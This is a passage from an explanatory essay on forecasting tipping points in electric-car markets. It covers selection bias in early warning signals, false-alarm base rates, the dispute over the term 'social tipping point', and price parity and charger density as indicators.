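Studying only systems that are known to have switched makes the signals look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept conditions constant, so no threshold was approaching. Even so, 266 of 1,000 simulated populations collapsed by chance, and variance and autocorrelation tended to rise just before these collapses.

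Both statistics rose because those populations had crossed the critical size by chance. To do that, a population has to take many downward steps in quick succession, and those steps resemble one another and carry it far from its usual level. Studying only populations that collapsed therefore selects histories that happen to contain the supposed warning. Ending each series earlier could remove the false signal, but it could also remove a real one, and a forecaster would not know where to end it.

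The car markets probably did not change by chance, since batteries had been getting cheaper for years. But testing the method only on markets that have already changed cannot show how often it gives false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 markets are close to a switch, and the signal appears in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90. It detects 80 percent of the coming switches, but only 8 of the 26 markets with a signal, or 31 percent, are about to switch. To measure how often false alarms occur, researchers would need to calculate the signals in advance for many markets, including some that later stall.

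Acting on a forecast can also change what happens. Krueger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stopped adding nutrients to a lake once the indicators passed preset limits, and a developing algal bloom reversed. In the Exeter announcement, Lenton advised manufacturers to move investment from combustion cars to electric ones or risk being left behind. If they follow that advice, they will help make the forecast come true, so its success would be weaker evidence that the market was about to tip anyway.

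### The dispute over social tipping points

Researchers also disagree about whether "tipping point" is a useful name for such changes. In *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023), Manjana Milkoreit warned that others were overusing it. In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025), Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues argued that a term covering ocean currents, clean-energy prices and food waste gives little insight into any of them. The term also suggests a precise threshold where none may exist.

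Kopp and colleagues recommend saying separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying. The loss of an ice sheet, for instance, is irreversible and self-amplifying but not abrupt on a human timescale. They also argue that people can judge whether a social change is irreversible only in retrospect, and may disagree about which changes are desirable. For example, in December 2023 the head of OPEC warned of a "tipping point" in pressure against fossil fuels, which climate campaigners would have welcomed. Kopp and colleagues still thought research on positive social tipping points could be valuable where it clarified the potential for rapid change, as with electric cars.

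Milkoreit joined Lenton, Steven Smith and Frank Geels in a published reply in 2025, so her warning about overuse was not a rejection of the concept. Lenton had defended applying it to cars in his exchange with the referees, where he and his co-authors defined the tipping point as the critical mass at which one more adopter eventually leads most others to adopt. They argued that producing more electric cars makes them cheaper, more cars attract more chargers, and buyers influence one another. Petrol cars had benefited from similar feedbacks when they overtook steam and electric cars in the early 20th century.

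*A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* turns this defense into a series of questions, including whether a similar system has tipped before and whether the feedbacks driving change could overwhelm those resisting it. For electric cars in Britain, it cites Norway as a precedent and lists lobbying and misinformation as sources of resistance. *Tipping into Confusion*, a comment on Kopp and colleagues' article, likewise treats "tipping point" as shorthand for a change in a system's feedbacks.

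These replies give the term a testable meaning, but critical mass is a different threshold from the one that slowing is supposed to detect. It is a number of users, while slowing occurs as outside conditions approach the point where the old state stops being stable. A sudden push, like the temporary subsidy in the earlier example, could therefore carry a market past its critical mass without any slowing beforehand.

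Krueger and colleagues compare 11 cases, including magnets, lakes, segregated neighborhoods and energy systems. They find that abruptness, irreversibility and predictability do not usually occur together. Physicists use "critical" for continuous transitions, while tipping-point researchers use it for abrupt ones. Krueger and colleagues think formal models can still help social researchers state clearer hypotheses, if those researchers check whether each model's assumptions hold. For electric cars, this would mean testing separately whether adoption encourages further adoption, whether it rises abruptly and whether it lasts after subsidies end.

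### Price parity and charging points

Forecasters can also watch for *price parity*, when the new product costs no more than the old one. Global Tipping Points' *Improving passenger transport with the transition to electric vehicles* (2023) treated parity itself as a tipping point. It reported that electric cars had reached parity in total ownership costs in the EU and China, and projected parity in purchase price in most markets before 2030.

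Parity can give a forecaster a date, unlike critical slowing down. Mercure and colleagues estimated that battery costs fall by 15 to 21 percent each time cumulative production doubles. Suppose an electric car's battery costs $8,000 and has to fall to $5,000 for the car to reach parity with a comparable petrol car. At 20 percent per doubling, that takes 2.1 doublings, or about three years if production doubles every year and a half. At 15 percent, it takes more than four years. The date also depends on continued growth in sales, which is partly what the forecaster wants to predict.

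Mercure and colleagues call parity a necessary but not sufficient condition for tipping. It may not even be necessary, because in Loch and Huberman's model a market can switch before the new technology catches up. Parity can also result from earlier adoption. In Britain, three-year-old electric cars reached parity in several parts of the market in early 2023, around the time that many cars from expiring leases came up for resale.

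Adner and Kapoor's work on complements suggests checking the charging network as well. *Exponential adoption of battery electric cars* warns that slow construction of chargers could slow adoption. But the number of chargers per car is easy to misread, because it can fall while the network improves. Mercure and colleagues found that it generally starts between 0.5 and 1.5 and settles near 0.2 as electric cars spread. A country that went from 10,000 cars and 10,000 chargers to a million cars and 200,000 chargers would have a fifth as many chargers per car but 20 times as many chargers.

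Complements such as home chargers also affect who benefits from parity. The dealer at the British trade meeting said that drivers typically save £154 a month by switching to a small used electric car, if they have room for a home charger. Drivers who depend on public charging may save much less, so a forecaster needs to know how many households can charge at home as well as the average price of a car.
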